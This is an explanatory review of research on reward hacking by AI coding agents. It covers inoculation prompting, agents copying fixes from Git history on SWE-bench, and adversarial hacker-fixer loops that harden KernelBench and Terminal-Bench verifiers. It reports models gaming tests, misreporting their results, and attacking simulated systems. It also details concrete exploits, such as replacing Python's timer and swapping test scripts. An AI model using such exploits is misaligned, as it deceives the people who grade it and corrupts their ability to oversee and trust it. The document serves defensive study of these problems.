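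Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept finding honest solutions and never went back to hacking, although the smaller model did. When they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner at lower limits. An exploit that disappears early in training may therefore return later in a form that works.

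Their penalty uses a signal from inside the model. From pairs of sentences that did or did not describe taking a shortcut, none of them about coding, they derived a "shortcut direction" in its activations, much like the length direction that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. Each attempt gets a score z for how strongly it points in that direction relative to the others in its group. In one version of the method, the reward becomes

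r′ = r − α × max(z, 0)

with α = 2. A hack that passes the tests earns 3.5 points. If its z is 1.5, the penalty leaves it with 0.5, the same as an honest program that compiles but fails. An honest solution with a z of 0.5 would also lose a point, so the method depends on how well the score separates hacks from honest work. In this setting, it ranked a hack above an honest attempt about 97% of the time.

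Wu and Tang report that penalizing the reward suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations during generation. They deliberately gave the models write access to create a clean test case, and they acknowledge that withholding it would usually be simpler. For this exploit, fixing the harness that way takes less work than either method and is more certain to succeed.

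Penalizing the hacks that a monitor flags can also teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues therefore propose GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from flagged hacks to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing those hacks. The developer deletes these parameters after training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, deleting them could prevent hacking while the model still learned the task, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

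### Preference training after the hacking

Developers usually also give a model preference training, but in Anthropic's experiments this removed only part of the misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. After preference training on chat-like prompts, the hacking models no longer misbehaved in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools.

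Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this pattern with models trained to write insecure code, which also causes emergent misalignment. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers like code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

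Mixing the two kinds of data left a much larger problem. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing, but 22.3% of the time with the coding format. Production training also mixes sound and faulty tasks, so a model could pass a general safety test and still misbehave on prompts that resemble the faulty ones. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the effect may be larger or smaller under reinforcement learning.

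### Inoculation prompting: allowing the exploit

In inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, or describe it as acceptable, and then remove that text after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning models on example solutions, some of which hacked their tests. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", the models still learned to code but learned much less of the hacking.

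Their explanation is that a model that already hacks when asked learns little from examples in which the prompt requests hacking, so training puts less pressure on it to hack without being asked. Consistent with this, the prompts that made the model hack most before training generally worked best. The developer must know in advance which behaviour to name, and in some cases the method made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

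In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the models still learned to hack, but inoculation cut their broader misconduct by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Inoculation may work because calling the exploit acceptable breaks the association between cheating and bad character. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation when training Claude.

Replications have produced conflicting evidence on whether inoculation prompts reduce misconduct. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six versions of the prompt. It learned to hack under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked it to. In two of the tests, the highest rates of misconduct came from runs with inoculation prompts. Jose and Stastny's prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models hacked, but otherwise misbehaved about as little as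 models that had never learned to hack. Their result is stronger evidence because they repeated each condition five times and their uninoculated models showed substantial misconduct for inoculation to prevent. Golechha and colleagues had one run per prompt and little misconduct to reduce.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model beforehand, without changing the training prompts. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But the documents didn't stop misconduct from spreading once the model learned to hack. Its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents.

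### What can bring the misconduct back

An inoculated model may still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues showed this with a dataset that taught models to imitate Hitler. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models rarely or never identified as Hitler without that prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

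Training conditions closer to Anthropic's reduced the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When given the same prompt again, it was misaligned on unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own, as happens in reinforcement learning. Similar prompts, and prompts that asked for right answers, had no visible effect on the model trained on its own answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the misalignment rate under the exact training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

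Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so they do not show that inoculated Claude models have such triggers. Their results still show that testing without the inoculation prompt is not enough. Testers should also try the exact prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite. This matters for coding models because users may well write something close to "your only goal is to pass the tests".

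### Eighty faulty environments

Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The resulting model pursued high scores strongly enough to attack simulated computer systems when that helped it complete a task. The model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations.

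The experiment used only faulty environments, which make up a much smaller share of ordinary training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude Opus on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. But it would do things it otherwise refused to do if the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was plainly visible, so a safety test without a grader would have missed this behavior.

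By then, Anthropic was also repairing the training environments. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned none, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments responsible, discarded three days of training, and resumed from an earlier copy of the weights. Going back to an earlier copy removes a learned habit completely if someone notices the habit soon enough.

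In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild the system and review the environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as hackable rewards and broken tasks, and put those back only after fixing them. Some faulty environments still reached training, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

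## Answers left within reach: SWE-bench and its successors

The models in Anthropic's experiments earned reward by interfering with the tests. On tasks drawn from real software projects, an agent can instead copy the answer, because the project's developers have already published a fix for the bug. A copied fix is correct code, so better tests don't catch it, but the score is no longer evidence that the agent could have written the fix itself.

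### Building a task from a past fix

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of such tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, each task includes the code before the fix, the issue (a written report of the bug), the developers' own fix (the gold patch), and the tests that came with it. The agent receives the old code and the issue, and has to write a patch. OpenAI notes that the agent cannot see the tests. The grader applies the patch, then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. These tests can be too weak to reject a wrong patch, which is a separate problem from leaking the correct one.

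The projects use Git, which stores each saved version of the code as a "commit". To prepare a task, the builders usually copy the whole project and reset it to the commit before the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains why the fix can survive this. A branch or tag is a named pointer to a commit, and a reset moves a pointer without deleting any commits. The visible files are then the old ones, but the commit with the fix is still in Git's database. Another branch or tag may point to it, and even if none does, Git by default keeps such commits for a grace period. The fix is usually also on GitHub, where many open-source projects publish their code, and in later releases of the software.

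### The discovery and the first patches

In September 2025, a report on SWE-bench's public issue tracker showed that agents had been reading later commits, sometimes including the fix. The maintainers already had code to hide later history, but it had missed some of it. They released new containers (the packaged environments agents work in) with the later commits removed. They believed only recent models had used the loophole, and only in a small fraction of runs.

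Evidence from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fits that belief. CAISI searched its own logs from 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers had screened. OpenAI's o3 had used newer code to write its solution on two of the tasks. Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later commits, but never the fix for the issue it was working on.

Training can make this rare behaviour common. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The model had been reading fixes in the Git history. After Poolside cleaned the history, the model looked for them on the web instead. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi also found the original SWE-bench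 fault in its training and applied SWE-bench's official repair to the training environments it had built.

### Qwen's blocker

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained by reinforcement learning. The team began with the standard protections, removing branches, tags and remotes (the stored addresses of online copies) from each project. Later in training, the agents found other ways to reach the fix. They tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or used general download commands to fetch its history.

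The team kept network access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, but added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a network keyword such as "git" or "curl". The agent then receives a message that the action is prohibited.

Without the blocker, the agents learned to use more Git commands to retrieve fixes as they became more capable. The team manually inspected runs with the blocker and judged that the hacking had effectively stopped. The average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 over training, which the team attributes to the agents' growing ability to work on long tasks. The report plots the score over training for both runs but does not estimate how much of the unblocked run's score came from copied fixes.

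A keyword rule can block an honest attempt to install a package directly from GitHub. It also does not cover downloading a newer release of the software from a package registry, which CAISI had already seen o3 do.

Blocking the shortcut from the start of training may also keep a model from learning to rely on it. *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepted attempts to look up fixes during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In a test without the restriction on Git commands, the model scored slightly lower. The paper suggests that the model had never learned to use the shortcut well, so trying it worked less often than solving the problem.

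Models that habitually search for leaked answers may keep doing so even when it no longer works. Gui tested coding models on 20 difficult tasks with the later commit history deleted and network access blocked. Nearly all of the models still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to training in environments that leaked answers. The Qwen and Poolside runs make that explanation plausible, but Gui's experiment did not vary the training.

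### Cursor's audit

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which sells coding tools and has its own coding model, Composer. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without seeing which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. Claude found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the Git history in 9%.

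Cursor then reran the benchmark with each project's history replaced by a single commit. It restored the original history only for grading and limited network access to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The table lists these drops in percentage points, along with those on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

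| Model | Drop on SWE-Bench Pro | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 Max's score dropped much less than the audit might lead one to expect. At a score of 87.1%, about 637 attempts passed, and 63% of those, or about 400, used a copied fix. But the score fell by only 14.1 points, or about 100 tasks, so the model could apparently solve most of the tasks without copying. Scale AI and the AI company Reflection found a similar pattern while revising the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of those once they blocked GitHub.

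The drop in score therefore understates how often a model copies. This matters in training because every copied fix that passes reinforces copying, even on tasks the model could have solved honestly. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to copying, since the stricter conditions removed online documentation and the project's earlier history, which developers often consult.

Cursor has an interest in the result, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, as less exposed to this problem, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor also ran SWE-bench in containers that predated the maintainers' repair, so some of the copying from git history there came from a fault that already had a fix. Hacking also increased when Cursor's prompt told the models to keep working without stopping.

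### Unearned passes and proven hacks

A pass can look suspicious even if the agent exploited nothing. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass unearned if the solution does not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They count it as a violation, or proven hack, only if the record of the run shows a concrete way of bypassing the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

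One GPT-5.6 run met all three conditions. The agent searched the history for the commit that had solved its task, read the code and submitted a nearly identical version. In a task from another benchmark, an agent fetched a web page that contained only an introduction, then claimed that the article stated the answer directly. Luo and colleagues counted that pass as unearned but not as a hack, because no evidence showed that the unsupported claim targeted a weakness in the grader.

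Luo and colleagues, at Scale AI, applied these definitions to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks:

1. A program scans each run for signs such as searches of the Git history or visits to outside websites.
2. A language model reads the run, whether or not the scan found anything, and labels it legitimate, unearned or a violation. The default is legitimate.
3. A second model challenges the label. It looks for a violation in a pass labelled legitimate, and tests the evidence against a pass labelled unearned.
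4. If the two disagree, another model decides. This changed 7.9% of cases.

To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs independently. They agreed on 31, and the models' labels matched theirs on all 31. These were probably the easier cases, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models label borderline ones.

Across 29 combinations of model and benchmark, the method found proven hacks on 196 tasks and other unearned passes on 117, counting each task once per combination. SWE-Bench Pro accounted for 138 of the 196. The table shows its results on the tasks that Luo and colleagues used to compare each developer's models.

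| Model | Passed tasks compared | Proven hacks | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 (4%) |

Nearly all of GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes lacked evidence of deliberate exploitation, while nearly all of those from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol were proven hacks. A single rate of unearned passes would hide this difference.

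The newest models may have stopped looking for the fixes, or may have had less access to them. Luo and colleagues did not give all models equal access to the history or the network, and they do not attribute the fall in hacking to better alignment. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but that explains little of the difference in hacking. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 hacked 24 and Fable 5.1 hacked four.

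### Closing a route and closing a channel

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks to see what a sound fix requires. For each, they looked for the smallest change that would block the leak, rebuilt the task and replayed the recorded exploit. They then had agents make new attempts at the task and reviewed any passes in the same way as before.

The first repair removed the gold patch from the history of a SWE-Bench Pro task. It had to change the container the agent used. The task's settings also named the commit with the fix, but the software running the benchmark ignored that field, so editing it would have had no effect. After the repair, the replayed exploit failed and new attempts passed legitimately.

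Another task asked for a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each found a published description in a different online repository. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so Luo and colleagues cut off network access. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, but its solution was legitimate, so the task was still solvable without the shortcut, though much harder.

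In the remaining case, on SWE-Bench Pro, an early repair blocked the recorded route through the history, and replaying the exploit failed as intended. But the replay tested only that route. A readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. After Luo and colleagues removed the copy, further attempts produced one legitimate pass and no leak. Three tasks are too few to show how often a second copy survives, and a few attempts without a leak don't prove that no copies remain.

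### Beam's safeguards

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the developer combines these protections in training. Reflection deletes later commits and other traces of the reference solution from each project, and grades the agent's patch in a separate environment. For each submission that passes the tests, a judge then examines both the submission and the verifier. Submissions that the judge classes as successful hacks earn zero reward.

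Separate grading stops an agent from gaining credit through changes outside its patch, but it doesn't prevent copying, since a copied fix is part of the patch and passes anywhere. Dan and colleagues found that agents without network access sometimes forged a missing software dependency. The forgeries they describe passed in the agent's own environment and failed in a clean one. The judge can catch an exploit that the other measures miss, but it makes mistakes, and Reflection doesn't report how many passing submissions the judge rejected.

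### Blocking access, removing the answer or changing the task

Of these remedies, only blocking access deals with copies on the web, which a benchmark's builders cannot delete. But the rules must cover every route, as the Qwen team found. Allowing only approved addresses is safer than blocking only forbidden ones, but even Cursor's approved package registries could contain a release with the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* allows agents to contact only the model itself. This restriction need not make the tasks too hard, since Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them under it, after engineers had repaired or discarded many faulty tasks.

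Removing the answer is more reliable for copies inside the container, because no command can retrieve a commit that is no longer there, but builders have to find every copy. They can leave agents the earlier history that developers normally use and delete only the later commits.

Neither measure stops a model from using a fix it remembers from training. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models so little information that finding the files to edit should have been impossible. The models still did far better on SWE-bench Verified than on other benchmarks, which suggests they had seen many of its tasks before.

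Changing the task can make it harder for a model to rely on a remembered solution. Reflection had an agent remove a substantial feature from a working project, then made restoring it the new task. It searched the container for leftover copies and had other agents try to recover them. But if the project is public, the original feature may still be online, so the task also needs a restricted network. The feature may also be in the model's training data, so the model may still be able to solve the task from memory. Tasks from private code, which Cursor prefers, largely avoid both problems, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the tasks and their tests are sound.

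## Attack and repair loops on KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

Most of the SWE-bench repairs began when someone happened to notice an agent copying a fix. Two papers from 2026 automate the search by having one language model attack a grader and another repair it, in repeated cycles. They test the method mainly on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line inside a container and a technical task, such as configuring a server or training a model. KernelBench has a model write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor, and scores them by speed.

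### Counting the hackable tasks

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) first measures how many benchmark tasks can be hacked. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 tasks from five collections without doing the work. The models saw each task but not the verifier's code. A judge read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 75% of them as hacks. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. Of the 1,968 tasks, 323 were hackable.

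The team released the 3,632 successful hacks as a dataset, which Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Terminal Wrench*. In 2,243 of them, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. One disk-monitoring script ignored the diagnostic data and based its verdicts on words in the test files' names, such as "healthy" and "failing". A language model that checked the records for hacks was worse at recognising them without the agents' written reasoning.

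In October, members of the same team reported a higher count of hackable tasks, 409 of 1,860, in a second paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the three papers. SETA is a large collection of automatically generated tasks, and the other four collections belong to the Terminal-Bench family.

| Paper | Tasks examined | Hackable | From SETA | From the Terminal-Bench family | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
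|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The totals of 1,968 and 1,860 describe the same tasks, but the larger one includes 108 duplicates because some collections overlap. The June paper reports a rate of 16% because it divides a count without duplicates by the total that includes them. The correct rate is 17%.

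In their October paper, Zeng and colleagues do not explain the rise to 409. They report the same 3,632 hacks and 238 SETA tasks as the June paper, but twice as many tasks from the Terminal-Bench family. Duplicates can't account for the increase, because *Terminal Wrench* lists only 107 hackable tasks in that family even when it counts shared tasks twice.

All these counts are probably too low, since they depend on how hard the attackers tried. Zhong and colleagues' audit found 28 hackable tasks among the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks they later used for their main experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 36 of the 77 when given three new attempts at each, and pooling the attempts from three such experiments raised the number to 51.

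Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers had already attacked it once by running a cheating agent on the tasks and reviewing the results by hand. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a judge also reads every passing run that a developer submits, and a run that contains a hack scores zero. This protects the leaderboard but does not strengthen the verifier for anyone who trains on it.

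### Three ways to fake a display

One SETA task shows why a single patch may achieve little. The agent must set up a virtual display so that a server can take screenshots at three screen sizes. The verifier checks, among other things, that the relevant software packages are installed, the display process is running, and the program `xrandr` lists the three sizes.

Agents found three ways to pass without a working display. Some built empty packages with the required names, which the system reported as installed. Others started a dummy process whose command line looked like that of a real display server. Others replaced `xrandr` with a short script that printed the three sizes. If a developer responds by checking that `xrandr` is the genuine program, the fake packages and the dummy process still work. A developer who has seen only one of these hacks has no reason to look for the other two.

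### How the hacker–fixer loop works

The loop that Zhong and colleagues built has three roles, each played by a language model in its own container. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer repairs the verifier, and a solver tries to complete the task honestly. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it cannot pass. Each round then has three steps:

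1. **Attack.** The hacker makes up to three attempts. After a failure, it receives a summary of what it tried and why the verifier rejected it.
2. **Patch.** The fixer receives the record of a successful hack and the verifier's code. It can edit the tests and the container's setup, but not the task's instructions. If it thinks the hacker solved the task honestly, it can say so and leave the verifier alone.
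3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task once against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure for another try.

The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row within a round or the fixer judges three successive attacks to be honest work. In the display task, a patch that detects the fake `xrandr` would force the hacker to find another exploit in the next round, such as the fake packages.

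The solver guards against patches that also reject legitimate solutions. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, similarly recommends that people who repair tasks by hand rerun the normal solution after a fix.

### Verifier access and the shared defense pool

Two additions help the loop find more exploits with the same model. One is verifier access, which lets the hacker read the tests and the container's configuration. Normally, the agents that the repaired verifier will later grade cannot read these. The researchers remove this access for the last two of the ten rounds so that the loop ends with attacks under realistic conditions.

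A KernelBench task on 3D pooling shows how much access to the code can help a hacker. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. A hacker that had read the code raised its score by slowing down the reference. Its program searched Python's memory for the reference and made it do useless work before each run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In-loop hackers used this approach twice, but none of the 49 attempts without access to the code did.

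The shared defense pool stores repairs for tasks that use the same grading code. When a fixer finds a repair that isn't specific to its own task, it adds the repair to the pool. If the pool has changed by the next round, the other tasks skip the attack and import the new repairs. No task may skip the attack twice in a row, because the search for that task's own exploits would then stop.

### A stopped clock on KernelBench

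One repair can apply to many KernelBench tasks because the same program grades them all. The program compiles the agent's kernel, compares its output with the reference's, and times both. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the kernel takes 5, the score is 2.

The original verifier timed each kernel by calling Python's `time.perf_counter` before and after the kernel ran. Python allows running code to replace such a function, and the submitted kernel ran in the same process as the timer, so a submission could install a version that always returned zero. The verifier would then compute a runtime of zero and report an infinite speedup for unoptimised code.

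Agents also use this exploit without being asked to cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, reports that 134 of the kernels agents submitted, or 3.3%, tampered with timing functions. The benchmark's checks rejected 14.5% of all submissions for exploits of various kinds.

After 14 rounds on the 100 simplest KernelBench tasks, the pool held 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for task 001, a matrix multiplication, combined repairs that fixers had found while working on 13 other tasks. Zhong and colleagues sort them into six layers:

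| Layer | What the verifier does | An exploit it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Runs the reference and the submission in separate processes | Slowing down the reference |
| Saved originals | Stores Python's and PyTorch's own functions and types before loading the submission | Replacing the timer |
| Stack protection | Stops the submission from inspecting the code that called it | Reading or changing the verifier's variables |
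| Type checks | Rejects outputs that only promise a result | Postponing the computation until the clock has stopped |
| Timing checks | Waits for all GPU work to finish and varies the warm-up runs | Doing the work in a queue that the timer ignores |
| Unpredictable seeds | Generates test inputs that nobody can foresee | Preparing answers in advance |

### KernelBench results and the honest solutions it rejected

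Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. To test the result, Zhong and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the verifier. They collected 133 hinted attacks, in which the prompt described one of 15 exploits that other teams had published, and 49 unhinted attacks, in which the model had to come up with its own exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote 49 honest solutions. The researchers then scored the same submissions with successive versions of the verifier for task 001.

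The hinted attack success rate fell from 62% to 0%, and the unhinted rate from 76% to 0%. But before any correction, most versions of the verifier that the loop produced also rejected every honest solution. The researchers then showed the fixer a rejected honest solution and asked it to relax the checks that had rejected it. The table gives results with and without this correction.

| Version of the verifier | Hinted attack success | Unhinted attack success | Benign solve rate |
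|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 11, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Round 13, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The fault was in the validation step. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's fixed reference solution as the solver instead of a language model. Honest agents usually compile their kernels with a PyTorch function called `load_inline`, which the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never calls `load_inline`, so it still passed when the fixer disabled a Python module that the function needs, and the patch stayed.

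At round 11, after importing new repairs from the pool, the fixer tested them, unprompted, on a small program that used `load_inline`. The program failed, so the fixer narrowed the repair, and the benign solve rate rose to 94%. In the next two rounds, the fixer again imported the broad version from tasks whose fixers had not run this check. This overwrote the narrower repair, and the rate returned to zero. The loop had no `load_inline` test to prevent this.

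Even the round 11 version accepted only 22% of honest solutions by Claude Opus 4.7. The model's code often manages its own connection to NVIDIA's math library, and another repair broke such connections by starting a new thread for every timed run. The relaxed verifier accepted 92% of the model's honest solutions and none of its attacks.

At round 5, the unrelaxed verifier blocked almost all attacks because it rejected nearly everything, including honest work. Once it was relaxed to accept honest work again, most of the unhinted attacks succeeded. The zero attack success rates from round 8 onwards are better evidence of security because they stayed at zero after the same correction.

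Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12 times, partly to exclude some faster but less precise kernels that are arguably legitimate. These figures therefore leave out a cheat that makes a kernel appear three times faster when it is no faster, though a policy in training would earn reward for it.

Verifier access and the pool each reduced the success of hinted attacks. These attacks still succeeded 52% of the time when the loop had neither, compared with 6% with the pool alone and 2% with verifier access alone.

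### Fewer exploits and fewer honest passes on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is harder to repair because each task has its own tests. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as a real solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro again supplied the attacks and the honest attempts.

| | Original verifiers | Hardened verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attack success | 39% | 17% |
| Hinted attack success | 50% | 39% |
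| Benign solve rate | 76% | 65% |

The solver prevented the total failure seen on KernelBench, but the hardened verifiers still rejected honest work more often. One successful solution shows that a task remains possible, but not that the verifier accepts other valid approaches. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Hackers had passed by falsely reporting that training had converged, so the fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients with a reference. The test stopped the false reports, but it also failed honest agents that had added regularization, a common technique that changes the gradients.

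The hinted attacks came from eight exploits that human researchers had described. Most of them replace a program that the tests depend on, such as the Python interpreter. The most successful leaves a process running in the background that waits for the test script to arrive and swaps it for one that awards a pass. It worked 87% of the time before hardening and 73% after. All eight exploit the same weakness: the tests run in the container where the agent has just been working, so the agent can alter almost anything they use. A fixer that protects one program at a time has a long list to get through. (A few tasks, such as securely erasing a file, leave nothing in the container for any verifier to check.)

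Repairs can even make a verifier easier to exploit. When the hacker could not read the verifier, the success rate of hinted attacks rose from 43% to 51% after the repairs, counting only attacks that a judge confirmed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried exploits of this kind, so the fixer did not defend against them, while its other repairs added more code that such attacks could exploit.

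### Grading in a separate container

Zeng and colleagues deal with the shared container before the loop begins. They run the reference solution in a disposable container, record which files it changes, and from this derive a list of outputs that an agent should produce. After an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container and runs the tests there, so a replaced interpreter or a background process isn't carried over.

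The first version of the list is deliberately generous and usually includes the whole working folder, so an agent can still send across altered files along with its answer. The loop therefore lets the fixer edit the list as well as the tests. The hacker can read the verifier throughout, and a judge decides whether an attack that passed was really a hack. Each patch must then get through three checks:

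1. **Patch review.** A language model compares the verifier before and after, and blocks changes that hide the tests, weaken real checks or alter what the task requires.
2. **Replay.** The patched verifier must accept every known legitimate solution to the task. The collection starts with solutions gathered beforehand and grows during the loop.
3. **A fresh blind solve.** A solver attempts the task from the original instructions alone, without seeing the verifier or a reference solution.

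The blind solve can catch errors that replay misses. In one task, the agent had to build an image classifier that runs from the command line. The fixer shortened the list of files to copy, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. But the new solver's program was organised differently and needed a file that was no longer on the list. The system rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file while keeping its new checks against cheating.

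Of the three checks, replay mattered most on average. The benign solve rate for Claude Opus 5 ended at 91.2% with the full method, 87.6% when Zeng and colleagues removed only replay, and 71.2% when they removed all three checks. Removing only the blind solve or only the patch review did not lower the rate, so the evidence for those two checks comes more from individual tasks like the image classifier.

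### Results against three stronger attackers

The hardening model for Terminal-Bench was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the attackers were three stronger models. Zeng and colleagues tested 102 tasks, and each attacker tried each task three times under each condition. The hinted attacks used the same eight exploits as in June. In a new condition, the attacker could read the current verifier. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

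| Attacker | Stage | Benign solve rate | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before | 90.5% | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| | Separated | 91.2% | 19.9% | 3.9% | 89.9% |
| | After the loop | 92.5% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Before | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| | Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
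| | After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before | 80.7% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| | Separated | 81.4% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 78.4% |
| | After the loop | 79.1% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 40.2% |

Separation alone stopped most of the hinted attacks, as expected, because those exploits tamper with programs that the tests no longer use. The loop could not replace separation. In a version without it, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0% of hinted attacks after all the repairs.

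Separation did almost nothing against attackers that could read the verifier, because they could see which outputs would pass and didn't need to tamper with the tests. Only the loop lowered the success rate of these attacks, and they still succeeded 40% to 63% of the time. Given three attempts, Opus 5 broke 72% of the tasks. Attackers that know the verifier matter in practice because Terminal-Bench is public, so a future model may have seen its tests in training.

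Honest work was harmed far less than in June, with changes of about two percentage points at most. The two papers used different tasks and models, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the new checks helped, but the drop to 71.2% without the checks shows that they account for much of the improvement.

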